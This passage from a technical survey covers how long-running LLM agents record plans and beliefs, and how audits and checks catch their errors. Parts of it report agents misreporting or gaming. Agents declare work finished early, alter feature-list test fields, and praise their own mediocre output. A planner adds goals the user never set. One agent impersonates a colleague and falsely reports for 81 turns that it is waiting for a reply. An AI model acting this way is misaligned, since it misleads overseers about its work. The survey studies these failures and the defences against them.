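- A step fails or has an unexpected effect.
- The user changes a goal or a limit.
- The work exceeds its budget of time, money or risk.
- A new option passes a threshold set in advance, such as halving the remaining time.

Nowaczyk also recommends a budget for replanning itself. Otherwise an agent that keeps meeting the same error could draw up new plans indefinitely.

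As in Lawton and colleagues' system, a step counts as done only when the harness detects its expected effect, not when the agent merely expects the plan to work. Rao and Georgeff mention the "Little Nell" problem, in which an agent drops an intention because it believes that carrying it out will achieve the goal. A store can avoid this by keeping a step's expected effect separate from current beliefs until a test confirms it. When an effect has no simple test, the store should at least show whose judgement it records. Zhang and colleagues treat a completed plan entry as the agent's own judgement and use a separate evaluation to decide whether to accept the finished work.

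### Changing the method or changing the goal

If copying the orders over the network is too slow, the agent can compress them into a file and transfer that instead, which changes only its method. If it decides to copy only the last two years of orders, it has changed the user's goal, even though the edit to the plan may look just as small.

One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the original completion test would still pass. The orders on the two servers would match after the compressed transfer but not after the partial copy. The harness also has to check the limits. Taking the shop offline for a day might speed up the copying and still pass the test, but the operator may have ruled it out.

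An agent that works for someone else should revise its methods when they fail and keep the goal until the user changes it. If no method works, the agent can mark the goal as blocked and explain why, and the user can then decide whether a partial result is worth having. Rao and Georgeff describe an agent that does almost the reverse. It is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means, so it can change its goals but doesn't reconsider a method once it has chosen one.

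When a method fails, the agent should keep a record of the failure. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) writes that, in his experience building the general-purpose agent Manus, leaving failed actions and their error messages in the model's input is among the most effective ways to stop it from repeating mistakes, though he gives no measurements. In a store, the failed network copy could stay in the plan's history with its error, so that an agent in a later session doesn't try the same copy again.

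### Anthropic's feature list

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a store for coding jobs that are too long for one context window. Each new session starts with no information from earlier ones, and Anthropic found that compaction alone didn't solve this. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given only a brief request, such as building a copy of the claude.ai website, it tended to attempt everything at once. It would run out of context partway through a feature, and the next session had to guess what the half-written code was for. Later in a project, a new session would see that much of the application existed and declare the job finished.

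Anthropic's remedy starts with a session that only prepares the ground. An "initialiser" agent expands the user's request into a list of features, more than 200 for the website. Each has a category, a description, a series of steps for testing it and a field named "passes", which starts as false. One entry requires that the "New Chat" button create a fresh conversation, and its last step is to check that the conversation appears in the sidebar. The initialiser also writes a script that starts the application, creates a progress file and saves the first version in git. (It is the same model with the same tools as the later coding agent, and only the opening prompt differs.)

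In each later session, the agent reads the git history, the progress file and the feature list, then starts the application and tests its basic functions. It works only on the most important unfinished feature. At the end, it commits the code with a descriptive message and updates the progress file. If a change breaks something, the agent can use git to return to a working version.

| Failure | Remedy |
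|---|---|
| The agent declares the project finished too early | A full list of features, all marked as failing at first |
| It leaves bugs or unrecorded work behind | Git history, a progress file and a basic test at the start of each session |
| It marks a feature as complete without proper testing | Instructions to test each feature before marking it as passing |
| It spends time working out how to run the application | A start-up script |

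The coding agent may change only the "passes" field. Its prompt includes a strong warning that removing or editing tests is unacceptable because this could hide missing or faulty features. The agent can therefore report progress and choose its own method for writing the code, but it can't make the goal easier by rewriting the list's definition of a working feature.

However, the restriction is only an instruction. Anthropic chose JSON because the model was less likely to improperly change or overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown one, which implies that the model sometimes made improper changes. A harness could enforce the rule by comparing the file before and after each session and rejecting changes to any field the model isn't allowed to edit.

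The "passes" field could be wrong even with perfect enforcement, because the same agent writes the code and sets the field. Anthropic found that the agent sometimes ran small tests but missed that a feature didn't work end to end. Browser automation tools helped because they let the agent click through the application as a user would. The agent still couldn't see the browser's built-in pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

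The list may also differ from what the user wanted, because the initialiser turns a short request into hundreds of requirements. The user can best correct it before coding starts, since later sessions treat the list as fixed.

Anthropic's engineering report describes the improvement from browser testing as dramatic but gives no success rates, and it doesn't compare the harness with and without the restriction on editing. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner who credits the approach's structure, including "enforced testing". That is an opinion about the design, and the 2025 version prompted the agent to test but had no software to enforce it.

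### Planner, generator and evaluator

In 2026, Anthropic described a successor that divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. A generator writes the code in "sprints", each covering one feature. An evaluator uses the running application in a browser and grades the sprint on several criteria. If any grade falls below a set threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a list of faults.

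The main change to the store is the sprint contract. Before the generator writes any code, it proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree, so the generator no longer decides alone what counts as done. One contract, for the level editor of a video-game maker, had 27 criteria.

Anthropic introduced the evaluator because agents tended to praise their own work even when it was mediocre. The separate evaluator was also lenient in early runs, when it found real faults but judged them minor and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its prompt several times before its grades seemed reasonable.

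The planner left out technical detail because a mistake there would carry through to everything built on it. But it had instructions to be ambitious about scope and to look for places to add AI features. From a one-sentence request for a game maker with four named features, it produced a specification with 16 features, including music and shareable links. The additions may be welcome in a demonstration, but they are new goals that the user didn't set. Under the rules above, they would remain proposals until the user accepted them.

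Anthropic compared the full harness with a single agent on the game maker, using Opus 4.5 for both. In the single agent's version, the characters didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a game that the engineer could play, although a wall blocked the way through one level. The comparison used only one run of each, and the harness's designer judged the results. The harness also cost over 20 times as much, so the comparison doesn't show what a single agent could have done with a similar budget. It also doesn't show how much the contracts contributed.

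Some of the structure soon became unnecessary. The earlier harness used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began wrapping up its work as it neared what it estimated to be its context limit, giving up a goal that was neither achieved nor impossible. Anthropic dealt with this by clearing the context window and starting a fresh agent from a written handoff. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't behave this way, so the new harness relied on ordinary compaction.

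With Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the sprints and their contracts as well, and had the evaluator grade the work only after the generator had finished building. In a test that took about four hours and cost about $124, the agents built a music-production program, and the evaluator still caught important gaps, such as a record button that switched on and off without recording anything. Anthropic also kept the planner, because the generator built less ambitious applications without it. Anthropic removed one component at a time, which is better than changing everything at once, but it reports no repeated trials. It concludes that each part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and that developers should retest those assumptions with every new model.

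This is good advice for parts that exist to improve performance. But a contract or feature list also gives a person something to inspect, which is still useful when the model can manage without it.

### Manus's to-do file

Manus originally kept its plan in a file named "todo.md", which the agent rewrote as it completed each item. Ji explains that a typical task took about 50 tool calls, long enough for the model to drift from its goal. Rewriting the list repeated the goal and the remaining steps at the end of the input, where the model was more likely to use them. Users could also read the file, but its stated purpose was to direct the model's attention.

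By December 2025, Manus had replaced its constantly rewritten plan with one that a separate planner agent returns as a structured object. The harness adds this plan to the model's input only when needed. Schmid (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, reports from a webinar with Ji that the rewriting had wasted about 30% of tokens in earlier versions.

Schmid reports the 30% figure second-hand and doesn't explain how Manus measured it. It also can't be converted directly into money, because the cost of the to-do file would depend on which kinds of token the 30% includes. Ji writes that Manus processed about 100 input tokens for every output token, and that for one Claude model, input cached from an earlier call cost a tenth of the normal price.

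Repeated rewriting can also leave old plans in the transcript. Ji advises developers to only add to the model's input, never edit earlier parts, so that computation saved from earlier calls can be reused. Under that rule, each rewrite leaves the previous list in place, with finished steps still marked as unfinished. A plan object outside the transcript avoids most of these copies, but someone has to decide when the model needs to see it. If the harness shows it too rarely, the drift that the to-do file was meant to prevent could return.

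Neither account compares Manus's success rate with and without the file, or before and after the change. The closest controlled evidence is from Mehta and Datta, who detected no benefit from keeping a plan in a shortened input, but they didn't test a list that the agent keeps up to date.

In AgentEvolver, Zhang and colleagues include a short, current index of the plan in every request to the model and keep the details of objectives, acceptance criteria and past decisions in linked records that the agent can look up. Their system solved 82.08% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro Public, a set of software problems, compared with 79.07% when it couldn't revise its own tools and methods. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the plan, and they acknowledge that measuring each mechanism's contribution would require further tests.

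## How accurately do language models keep their own records?

In many agents, the model rewrites its own record of its beliefs after each tool result, and nothing checks the new version. The next step starts from that version even if it is wrong.

In *ABBEL* ("Acting through Belief Bottlenecks Expressed in Language"), Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) tested the strictest form of record-keeping, a bottleneck design. The model chooses each action from the record alone and can't reread the transcript, so any mistake in the record can affect what it does.

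### Two calls per step

ABBEL calls the model twice at each step. The first call writes a new belief state, $b_t$:

$$b_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid p_I, p_b, b_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

Here π is the model, and everything after the bar is text that it can read: the task instructions (p_I), a request to update the beliefs (p_b), the previous belief state, and the last action and its result. The second call chooses an action from the new belief state, with a request to act (p_a):

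$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid p_I, b_t, p_a)$$

To update the record, the model receives a general request for all the important new information and an instruction not to mention future actions, so the record contains beliefs but no plan.

Lidayan and colleagues compared ABBEL with two other versions of each agent, one that reads the full history and writes no beliefs, and one that writes beliefs but also keeps the full history. If writing beliefs distracts the model, both versions that write them should do worse than the one that doesn't. If the harm comes from losing the full history, only ABBEL should do worse.

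### How an error spreads in Wordle

In Wordle, a player has six tries to guess a secret five-letter word. After each guess, the player learns which letters are in the right place, which are in the wrong place and which are not in the word.

In one of the printed examples, the secret word is GUARD. DeepSeek R1 has recorded that the word contains R, but not in second place, and doesn't contain C, O, N or Y, which fits a first guess of CRONY. The agent then guesses STARE, learns that A and R are in the right places and that S, T and E are absent, and correctly adds all of this to its record.

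Suppose the model had also mistakenly listed D as excluded. At the next step, nothing else in its input would contradict this. It would avoid words containing D, so it would get no feedback on that letter. It might guess QUARK and learn that U is in the right place and that Q and K are absent. No ordinary word would then fit the record. The model could tell that something was wrong, but not which of its ten excluded letters was the mistake.

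With the transcript, it could look back at CRONY, STARE and QUARK, see that it had never tried D, and correct the record immediately.

### What the tests found

Lidayan and colleagues ran 40 tasks in each of five settings, including Wordle. In Mastermind, the agent has to find a four-digit code and learns only how many digits are right and how many are misplaced. In Twenty Questions and Guess My City, it narrows down the answer by asking questions. In the customer-service setting, it diagnoses a fault from a customer's replies.

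| Model | Largest fall in success, compared with full history | Average length of beliefs at step 20, compared with the history |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 50% | 21% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17% | 52% |

The drops are from each model's worst setting, and each model lost little or nothing in some other settings. Where ABBEL did much worse than the version with the full history, it generally also did worse than the version with both history and beliefs. This suggests that losing the history caused most of the drop. With 40 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

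In settings where R1 succeeded about as often with ABBEL's record of beliefs as with the full history, it used 24% fewer reasoning tokens per step with ABBEL, despite the extra call. When R1 had both the history and its beliefs, it often ignored the beliefs and worked everything out again from the history.

Length alone didn't guarantee success, although Gemini's smaller losses might suggest that longer records are better. In Twenty Questions, Gemini's recorded beliefs grew longer than the history but had no clear advantage over R1's short summaries.

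Two printed records from that game also differ in how easily a reader can find errors. The answer was "waistcoat" both times, and after 15 questions both agents were far from it. R1's summary describes a strapless bridal top. Gemini's record lists 15 numbered facts, from which Gemini had concluded that the item was a short-sleeved shirt worn with a tuxedo. Another language model answered the questions, and some of its answers may have been wrong. A person reading Gemini's list can at least find a suspicious fact, that the garment has short sleeves, because a waistcoat has none. R1's summary mixes the answers with R1's own conclusions, so a reader can't tell where it went wrong.

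These models were current in 2025 and newer ones are much stronger, so the size of the losses may be out of date.

### Kinds of error

Lidayan and colleagues found that wrong beliefs came mainly from faulty inference, such as assuming that a Mastermind code can't repeat a digit, and from invented memories of earlier steps.

The paper gives an example of the second from Mastermind. The secret code was 4518, and R1's record had narrowed the possibilities to 12 codes. R1 guessed 4517, and the feedback was that three digits were right and none was misplaced. Only three of the 12 codes fit that result: 4518, 4527 and 4537. But R1 cited feedback on a guess it had never made and concluded from it that the code ended in 7. Its new record kept 4527 and 4537 and dropped the correct code.

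Lidayan and colleagues report that models corrected such errors when later feedback contradicted them, but sometimes had too few turns left to recover. If R1 had tried 4527 next, the feedback would have shown that only two digits were right, which also rules out 4537. R1 would then have had to find the error in its record without being able to reread the earlier feedback.

*TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors by what an update does to the record, using examples from two earlier memory agents.

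| Error | What the update does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out important new information | The dates of a split and a reunification are missing |
| Corruption | Distorts or deletes something correct | Voltaire moves from the 18th century to the 17th |
| Hallucination | Adds something that neither the input nor the old record supports | An unsupported statement about a man called John W. Ingram |

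One update can combine several of these errors. In one case, R1 invented feedback, drew a false conclusion from it and deleted the correct code. A person who saw only the new record would find two plausible codes and no sign of a problem.

An error can also persist after the agent observes evidence against it. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed two false beliefs in a simulated science experiment. The agent's memory stated that the agent was in the bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The update corrected the location but not the contents of the pot. The false belief about the pot remained through further observations, then became ambiguous and finally disappeared, but the record never stated that the pot was empty. The recorded location later became wrong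 again.

A model can therefore accept one correction and miss another in the same update. This one run isn't evidence of how often that happens, because Choi and colleagues chose it after the fact and the model was small (about three billion parameters).

The design of the record may contribute to the problem. *Belief Memory* (2026) argues that storing a single conclusion as fact lets errors reinforce themselves, because the agent no longer has the alternatives. It proposes storing several possibilities, each with a probability. In the pot example, the record could have listed both "empty" and "contains something", and each new observation would have raised the probability of "empty".

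Newer models still make some of these errors. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), which discusses models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, found that invented memories were rare in normal use but more common when a model made hundreds of updates in a row. Accounting tasks were the most sensitive, because one missing or invented transaction usually made the final balance wrong. Newer models were better at following hints about how to organise their memory, but often failed to organise it properly without them.

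### Training on the records

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for completing a task, which gives it little guidance on what to record. An agent can lose a game because of a bad second update or a bad last guess, and the reward is the same. Lidayan and colleagues therefore added a reward for the record itself, which they call belief grading:

1. The agent works through a task and writes a belief state at each step.
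2. For each step, the model writes another belief state from the same input.
3. A grader scores both versions.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the version with the higher score.

If a belief state scores badly enough, the grader ignores the rest of that run, so the model isn't penalised for errors it inherited.

The first test used Combination Lock, a three-character version of Wordle, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. A program can work out from the game's history exactly which characters are still possible in each position. A belief state earned one point if it matched the program's answer and none otherwise.

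| Version after training | Wrong guesses per game | Peak tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 9.7 | 2,050 |
| ABBEL, rewarded only for results | 10.8 | 1,050 |
| ABBEL with belief grading | 9.0 | 800 |

Grading let ABBEL catch up with the version that used the full history. ABBEL's small lead could be chance, because each version had only three training runs, and the two tied at 8.3 wrong guesses with a model twice the size.

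Most real tasks have no such answer key, so the second test used a grader that doesn't need one. The agent received a vague request for a Python function and could ask a simulated user up to ten questions before submitting its code. The grade measured how well the model could predict the user's latest reply, o_t, if it read the new belief state:

$$f(b_{t+1}) = \log \pi(o_t \mid p_I, b_t, a_t, b_{t+1})$$

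If the new belief state includes what the user said, the reply is easier to predict and the score is higher. The old belief state is also in the input, so repeating old information doesn't raise the score.

After training, the agent with full history passed 51.9% of the hidden tests, ABBEL passed 45.5%, and ABBEL with grading passed 47.9%. Lidayan and colleagues write in their introduction that grading cut the gap to full history from 21% to 8%, but their results table supports a smaller improvement. The gap shrank from about 12% to 8% in tests passed, and from about 20% to 9% in tasks where the code passed every test. The introduction therefore seems to take its starting figure from the second measure and its final figure from the first. The gain of 2.4 points in tests passed is also not much larger than its margin of error.

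This kind of grade can show that the record matches what the user said, but not that what they said was true or important.

Yang and colleagues also trained a model on its individual updates. A second model graded each update for coverage, preservation and faithfulness, which correspond to the three errors in their classification. The trained model made 40% fewer omissions, 79% fewer corruptions and 50% fewer hallucinations than the best earlier system on each error.

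### Memory mixed with reasoning

Lidayan and colleagues also trained ABBEL to keep its records short, using a penalty on the longest belief state in each run:

$$\text{penalty} = -k \, \max\left(0, \; \max_t |b_t| - T_{\min}\right)$$

The length |b_t| is in tokens, k sets the strength of the penalty, and T_min is the length allowed without penalty, here 400 tokens. The penalty applies only to the longest belief state because its length determines how much computer memory the agent needs.

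Such a penalty requires the record to be separate from the model's reasoning. An earlier design, *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025), combines the two. At each turn, the model writes a single block of text in which it summarises the past and works out what to do next. The harness then deletes the older text. Penalising the length of this block would also discourage the model from reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on pairs of factual questions that required searches, and rewarded it only for correct answers. They then tested it on up to 16 questions at once. With 16 questions, it answered 1.97 correctly on average, compared with 0.57 for a model twice its size without this training. Its peak token use was 27% of the larger model's. With two questions, the larger model did slightly better.

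That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the memory design from the effect of the training. Lidayan and colleagues made a fairer one by training every version from the same 7B model on two questions at a time.

| Version | Correct out of 2 | Correct out of 16 | Peak tokens with 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.80 | 3.63 | 9,613 |
| MEM1, retrained | 0.75 | 2.47 | 1,086 |
| ABBEL | 0.73 | 3.44 | 1,039 |
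| ABBEL with length penalty | 0.67 | 3.45 | 729 |

With 16 questions, ABBEL with the penalty answered 40% more questions correctly than MEM1, used a third fewer tokens at its peak, and did almost as well as keeping the full history. But with two questions it did worse than both, and even in its better result it answered less than a quarter of the questions correctly.

Keeping reasoning out of the record may have helped because a shorter record is easier to work from. Leaving reasoning out also makes some errors less likely to be mistaken for facts. In a printed MEM1 record, the model infers which of two directors is older from the release dates of their films, though release dates don't show this. If that conclusion stays in the memory, later steps may treat it as something the agent looked up.

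Separate records can still be wrong. In one case, an agent was asked whether the building at 200 West Street is taller than the one at 888 7th Avenue. Its record, which Lidayan and colleagues print as an example of concise beliefs, instead compares 888 7th Avenue with a building at 110 West 7th Street. The record is short and clear, but a reader would notice the wrong address only by checking it against the question.

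A model that hasn't trained with a bottleneck may perform poorly with one. When Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4o with MEM1's prompt and deletions in WebShop, a simulated online shop, its score fell from 25.5 to 13.8. A small model they had trained on the same kind of task scored 70.9. This skill may not carry over to other tasks. When Yang and colleagues tested MEM1 on a mixture of reading, classification and summarising tasks, it averaged 22.0, compared with 58.8 for a baseline that kept the long text in its input.

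### Records beside the transcript

A record can also supplement the transcript. *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024) had agents restate the goal and their current state before each action while keeping the earlier text. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, the state included the agent's location, what it was carrying and where it had been. With GPT-3.5, the share of tasks completed rose from 64% to 77%.

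To check the model's records, Rozanov and Rei wrote a program that tracked the state from the agent's successful actions. For example, if the environment accepted "go to fridge 1", the program set the location to fridge 1. The model's record matched the program's 88% of the time. That is fairly good for a model of that age, but the facts were very simple, and the program tracked them without the model's help.

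The improvement may not have come from recording the state. In tests averaged over five other models, adding only the state to the standard design left the share of ALFWorld tasks completed at 58%. Adding only the goal raised it to 65%, and adding both raised it to 66%. In TextCraft, a crafting game, adding only the state raised success from 23% to 34%, while adding only the goal raised it to 30%.

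Newer evidence comes from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), which describes an agent that estimates the probability of an event, such as a share price rising above its current level by a given date. The agent has up to ten steps to search the web and look up data. At each step, the model rewrites a structured record containing a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and open questions. By default, it can also read the full history.

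Murphy compared this with an agent that had the same tools and history but no record. He scored forecasts with the Brier Index, where p_i is the forecast probability and o_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100 \left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} (p_i - o_i)^2}\right)$$

Perfect forecasts score 100, and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Model | Score without the record | Change with the record | 95% interval |
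|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

These results cover about 400 questions, each run five times. The record clearly helped the two Gemini models, mostly on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, but it did not clearly help GPT-5.4. Murphy doesn't know why. One clue is that separate runs of the Gemini models agreed much more closely when they kept a record, but runs of GPT-5.4 did not. The record may also have led to better searches, but he couldn't test this.

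In a smaller experiment, Murphy removed the older history, so Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the question, its latest record, and the last action and result. On the 92 questions for which every run finished, this version scored 2.4 points higher than the full-history version. The 95% interval runs from −0.17 to 4.36, so the two could be equally good, but there is no sign of the large losses that ABBEL caused in some settings.

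One run shows that the recorded probability can lag behind the evidence. The agent was forecasting whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Its estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.05, then rose to 0.65 after it read that the president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it. The estimate stayed at 0.65 through seven steps of inconclusive searching, then fell to 0.28 in the final forecast. Murphy attributes this drop to the model combining two signs, already in its evidence, that the site used old static maps. The event didn't happen, so a person who had read only the estimate before the last step would have been misled.

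Calculating the probability explicitly didn't help in Murphy's test. Murphy had a model rate how typical each search result would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, then combined the ratings with Bayes' rule. On 80 questions with the same evidence, the best version scored 65.7, compared with 70.4 for the model's own written updates. In the Tiger game, calculated probabilities led to better choices than a written belief, but the rules of that game gave the exact error rate, whereas the ratings in Murphy's test were a model's guesses.

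### When is a written summary enough?

A written summary seems to work best when the agent knows in advance what it needs to record and can look up anything it missed. In the 16-question task, the questions were always in the model's input, so the record needed only the answers found so far. If the agent had dropped a useful search result, it could search again. The forecasting agent was in a similar position because it had a single question and could search the web. In these conditions, a short record can work about as well as the full history and take up much less space.

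The record is more likely to lose something important when the agent can't repeat an observation, or when each new result has to fit exactly with all the earlier ones. Both apply in Wordle and Mastermind, where a repeated guess uses up a turn and one wrong exclusion can rule out the answer. Both probably also apply to diagnosing a fault in a computer system, where restarting the machine may erase the evidence. An agent doing such work should be able to reread its original observations, even if it normally works from a summary.

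It may be better not to rely on the model for the parts of a record that must be most exact. In Mastermind, for example, a short program can keep the list of possible codes without inventing a guess or dropping a valid code, so the model only has to choose the next guess.

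## Does checking each update make agents more reliable?

Checking a proposed change before it enters the store seems to make agents more reliable, especially when the checker can observe the environment directly. But most of the evidence comes from the designers of two systems, and the checks can multiply an agent's token use.

There is plenty for a check to find. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The error behind the failure typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, a later message or observation contradicted it before the end, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question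 to someone else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. (A language model did the annotation, so the percentages are approximate.)

### Manager, executor and auditor

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, divide an agent's work among three roles, each with its own context. In their main tests, the same model plays all three. Each round has four steps:

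1. The manager reads the task state and writes a contract for one subtask, with its goal, its limits and the conditions for completion. It has no access to the computer.
2. An executor carries out the contract, starting from a fresh context, and writes a report.
3. The auditor reads the contract and the report, but not the executor's transcript, and inspects the result with read-only tools.
4. The manager updates the task state from the audit, and the harness discards the executor's transcript.

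Only the task state and the audit reports persist. The task state lists requirements, artifacts (such as files the agent made) and facts about the environment, and marks each as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. An executor's claim to have finished doesn't change the task state by itself. The manager can mark an entry as completed only if the auditor found evidence for it and no sign of tampering. The harness monitors the files during the audit, and if the auditor alters one, the manager can't use its report to mark an entry as completed.

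In one task, the agent had to save screenshots of particular views in a scheduling program. One screenshot had the right filename but showed the wrong view, so a check that the file existed would have passed. The auditor opened the image and found the mismatch, and the manager assigned a new subtask to capture the correct view.

Ma and colleagues report the following results with Qwen 3.7-Plus, a model from Alibaba, where they also work.

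| Benchmark | Without the harness | With the harness | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (desktop programs and command line) | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work) | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |

The first two comparisons are fairly clean, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the model in both conditions. The OSWorld comparison is not. The agent without the harness could use only the graphical interface, one action at a time, while the agent with it could also run shell commands. The same problem affects a test with Claude Opus 4.7 on 34 OSWorld tasks, where the number completed rose from seven to 12. Two tasks in that test fell from a full score to zero. (The abstract gives these results as 20.0% and 34.3%, which would be correct for 35 tasks. The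 results table has 20.6% and 35.3%.)

Even the WeaveBench result doesn't show how much the audit contributed, because Ma and colleagues didn't test a version without the auditor. Some of the gain probably came from the store itself. In one run without the harness, the agent detected that a dialog box had stopped responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. With the harness, the task state recorded the failed attempt and the evidence still missing, so later executors could work on getting that evidence instead.

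### Checking beliefs in PoS

The auditor in LongHorizon-Harness, like the evaluator in Anthropic's coding harness, checks completed work. PoS, short for "Progression of States", checks the agent's beliefs after every action. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, define its store as

$$B_t = (W_t, G, \Delta_t^E, \Delta_t^A)$$

W_t describes the world through entities, their states and the relations between them. For example, a microwave is an entity, "closed" is its state, and a relation links it to the mug inside. Each state and relation has a provenance and a confidence score, with supporting evidence where available. G is the goal and the conditions for completing it. The other two parts list what the agent still has to learn to reach the goal (epistemic gaps, Δ^E), such as where the mug is, and what it still has to do (achievement gaps, Δ^A), such as heating the mug.

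The agent focuses on one gap until it is resolved, and chooses its actions from the store instead of the transcript. After each action, it writes a candidate version of the store. A second component, the Belief Sentinel, then looks for two kinds of problem in the entries that are new or changed:

- Internal inconsistency, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed.
- External inconsistency, such as a microwave recorded as open when the latest observation describes it as closed.

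The Sentinel sends its objections to the agent, which weighs them against the evidence, revises the candidate update and commits it. The Sentinel runs on the same model as the agent and can't veto an update, so the agent can commit a false belief despite an objection.

### Detecting stalled progress

An agent can keep a perfectly consistent record while getting nowhere. PoS looks for this in the eight most recent updates, using three signals:

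- Gap persistence, P, is the share of gaps open at the start of the period that stayed open throughout. PoS calculates it separately for epistemic and achievement gaps.
- Progress stagnation, S, is the share of updates that made no progress.
- Belief recurrence, R, measures how often the part of the record relevant to the current gap returns to nearly the same contents.

It combines them into a health score:

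$$H = 1 - \max_{X \in \{E, A\}} \left[ P_X \max(S, R) \right]$$

A score (H) of 0.25 or less means the agent is stuck. Suppose the agent has had one open question throughout the eight updates (so P is 1) and nothing in the record has recurred. PoS intervenes if two of the updates made progress, which makes S 0.75 and H 0.25, but not if three did, which makes H 0.375. Because the formula multiplies by P, an agent that closes more than a quarter of its gaps of each type during the period can't trigger an intervention.

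For practical tasks, the Sentinel judges whether an update made progress. For diagnosis, PoS measures how much the agent's confidence in its inferences has changed:

$$d_t = \frac{1}{2} \sum_x |c_t(x) - c_{t-1}(x)|$$

Here c_t(x) is the confidence in inference x, and a change above 0.30 counts as progress. If confidence in a database fault falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and confidence in a memory fault rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the change is 0.4. The formula gives the same result whichever explanation is right, so a large enough shift towards the wrong diagnosis also counts as progress.

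When PoS intervenes, it adds constraints to the agent's next choice of action. One depends on how the agent is stuck.

| Pattern | What the record shows | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Almost no change | Don't repeat the ineffective action |
| Cycle | The same situations keep recurring | Break the repeated sequence |
| Drift | Changes that don't affect the current gap | Return to the current gap |

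The other constraint depends on the type of gap. For an epistemic gap, the agent must look for evidence that distinguishes the possible answers. For an achievement gap, it must change something relevant to the task. The constraints stay in place until the health score rises above 0.25.

In one printed case, Kimi-K3, a Moonshot AI model, was investigating slow requests to an online shop's inventory service, which was also doing a lot of memory cleanup. The agent kept searching logs without learning whether the delay came from the database or from processing inside the service. PoS classified this as a static pattern with an epistemic gap and prompted the agent to find evidence that would separate the two explanations. After three more unproductive actions, the agent found that processor activity had risen during the incident. It then correctly diagnosed memory pressure in the inventory service.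 Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the processor readings alone didn't establish the type of fault.

### Comparison with transcripts and summaries

Luo and colleagues tested PoS on two benchmarks of practical tasks and two of diagnosis. They used 134 tasks from ALFWorld, the simulated household. LOCA-Bench has 15 tasks, such as arranging exams or updating stock, each in 35 versions of different lengths. RCA-100 has 103 failures of online services, and the agent must name the faulty component and the type of fault. They also used 604 medical cases from ClinDiag, in which the agent asks for findings one at a time before giving a diagnosis.

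The table compares PoS with the raw transcript and four other methods by the percentage of cases each got right. The four methods are ACON, which summarises older history; PACE, which shortens each piece of history according to its likely relevance; HiAgent, which summarises completed subgoals; and LongHorizon-Harness.

| Benchmark and model | Raw transcript | Best of the four other methods | PoS | PoS without consistency check | PoS without stall recovery |
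|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.7-Plus | 62.69 | 72.39 | 88.81 | 73.88 | 73.13 |
| ALFWorld, Kimi-K3 | 81.34 | 91.79 | 94.03 | 91.79 | 88.81 |
| ALFWorld, GLM-5.3 | 93.28 | 95.52 | 97.01 | 94.78 | 92.54 |
| LOCA-Bench, Qwen3.7-Plus | 43.62 | 52.57 | 56.38 | 44.57 | 48.19 |
| LOCA-Bench, Kimi-K3 | 69.71 | 70.86 | 74.29 | 67.43 | 69.52 |
| LOCA-Bench, GLM-5.3 | 62.86 | 65.90 | 70.86 | 62.67 | 65.71 |
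| RCA-100, Qwen3.7-Plus | 24.27 | 28.16 | 38.83 | 31.07 | 33.98 |
| RCA-100, Kimi-K3 | 36.89 | 41.75 | 51.46 | 48.54 | 46.60 |
| RCA-100, GLM-5.3 | 32.04 | 40.78 | 49.51 | 47.57 | 42.72 |
| ClinDiag, Qwen3.7-Plus | 38.91 | 41.89 | 45.03 | 44.54 | 42.38 |
| ClinDiag, Kimi-K3 | 49.17 | 51.82 | 54.80 | 54.47 | 50.83 |
| ClinDiag, GLM-5.3 | 46.85 | 46.19 | 52.15 | 51.49 | 48.51 |

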